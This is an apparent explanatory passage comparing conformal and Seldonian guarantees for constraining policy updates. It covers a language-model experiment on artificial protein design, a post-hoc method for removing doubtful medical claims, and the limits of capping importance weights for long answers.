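The conformal guarantee differs from a Seldonian one. With α = 0.05, a conformal method could produce a policy that breaks the rule half the time in one calibration out of ten, and a policy that never breaks it in the other nine. The average loss is 0.05, so the conformal guarantee holds, but a Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ = 0.05 could not exceed the limit that often. A Seldonian algorithm could, however, return a policy that always breaks the rule in 5% of runs and one that breaks it 5% of the time in the rest. Its average loss would be almost 0.10, which is above the conformal limit.

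The conformal guarantee holds whatever objective is used to train the new policy. But the cap on probabilities doesn't depend on reward, so it limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the advertising example, setting β = 1 loses a third of the improvement.

The experiments showed little or no such loss. In one, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without the adjustment, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. When the limit α was above 0.6, which still allowed most proposals to be infeasible, the adjusted policy sometimes found slightly better sequences than the unadjusted one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. In another optimisation task, with α = 0.4, the adjustment kept violations below the limit, and the reward was similar or slightly higher.

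In these tasks, avoiding violations also helps the search, because an infeasible proposal wastes a trial. A limit on harm is more likely to make a language model less helpful, since some requests force a choice between a helpful answer and a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues also tested answers to medical questions, but with a related method that leaves the model's policy unchanged and removes doubtful claims after the model has written its answer. This method kept the share of false claims within the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

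The cap may also work poorly for long answers. If training makes each word of a 200-word answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times more likely. A cap low enough to keep the importance weights manageable could then remove most of what the model learned. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used estimates.
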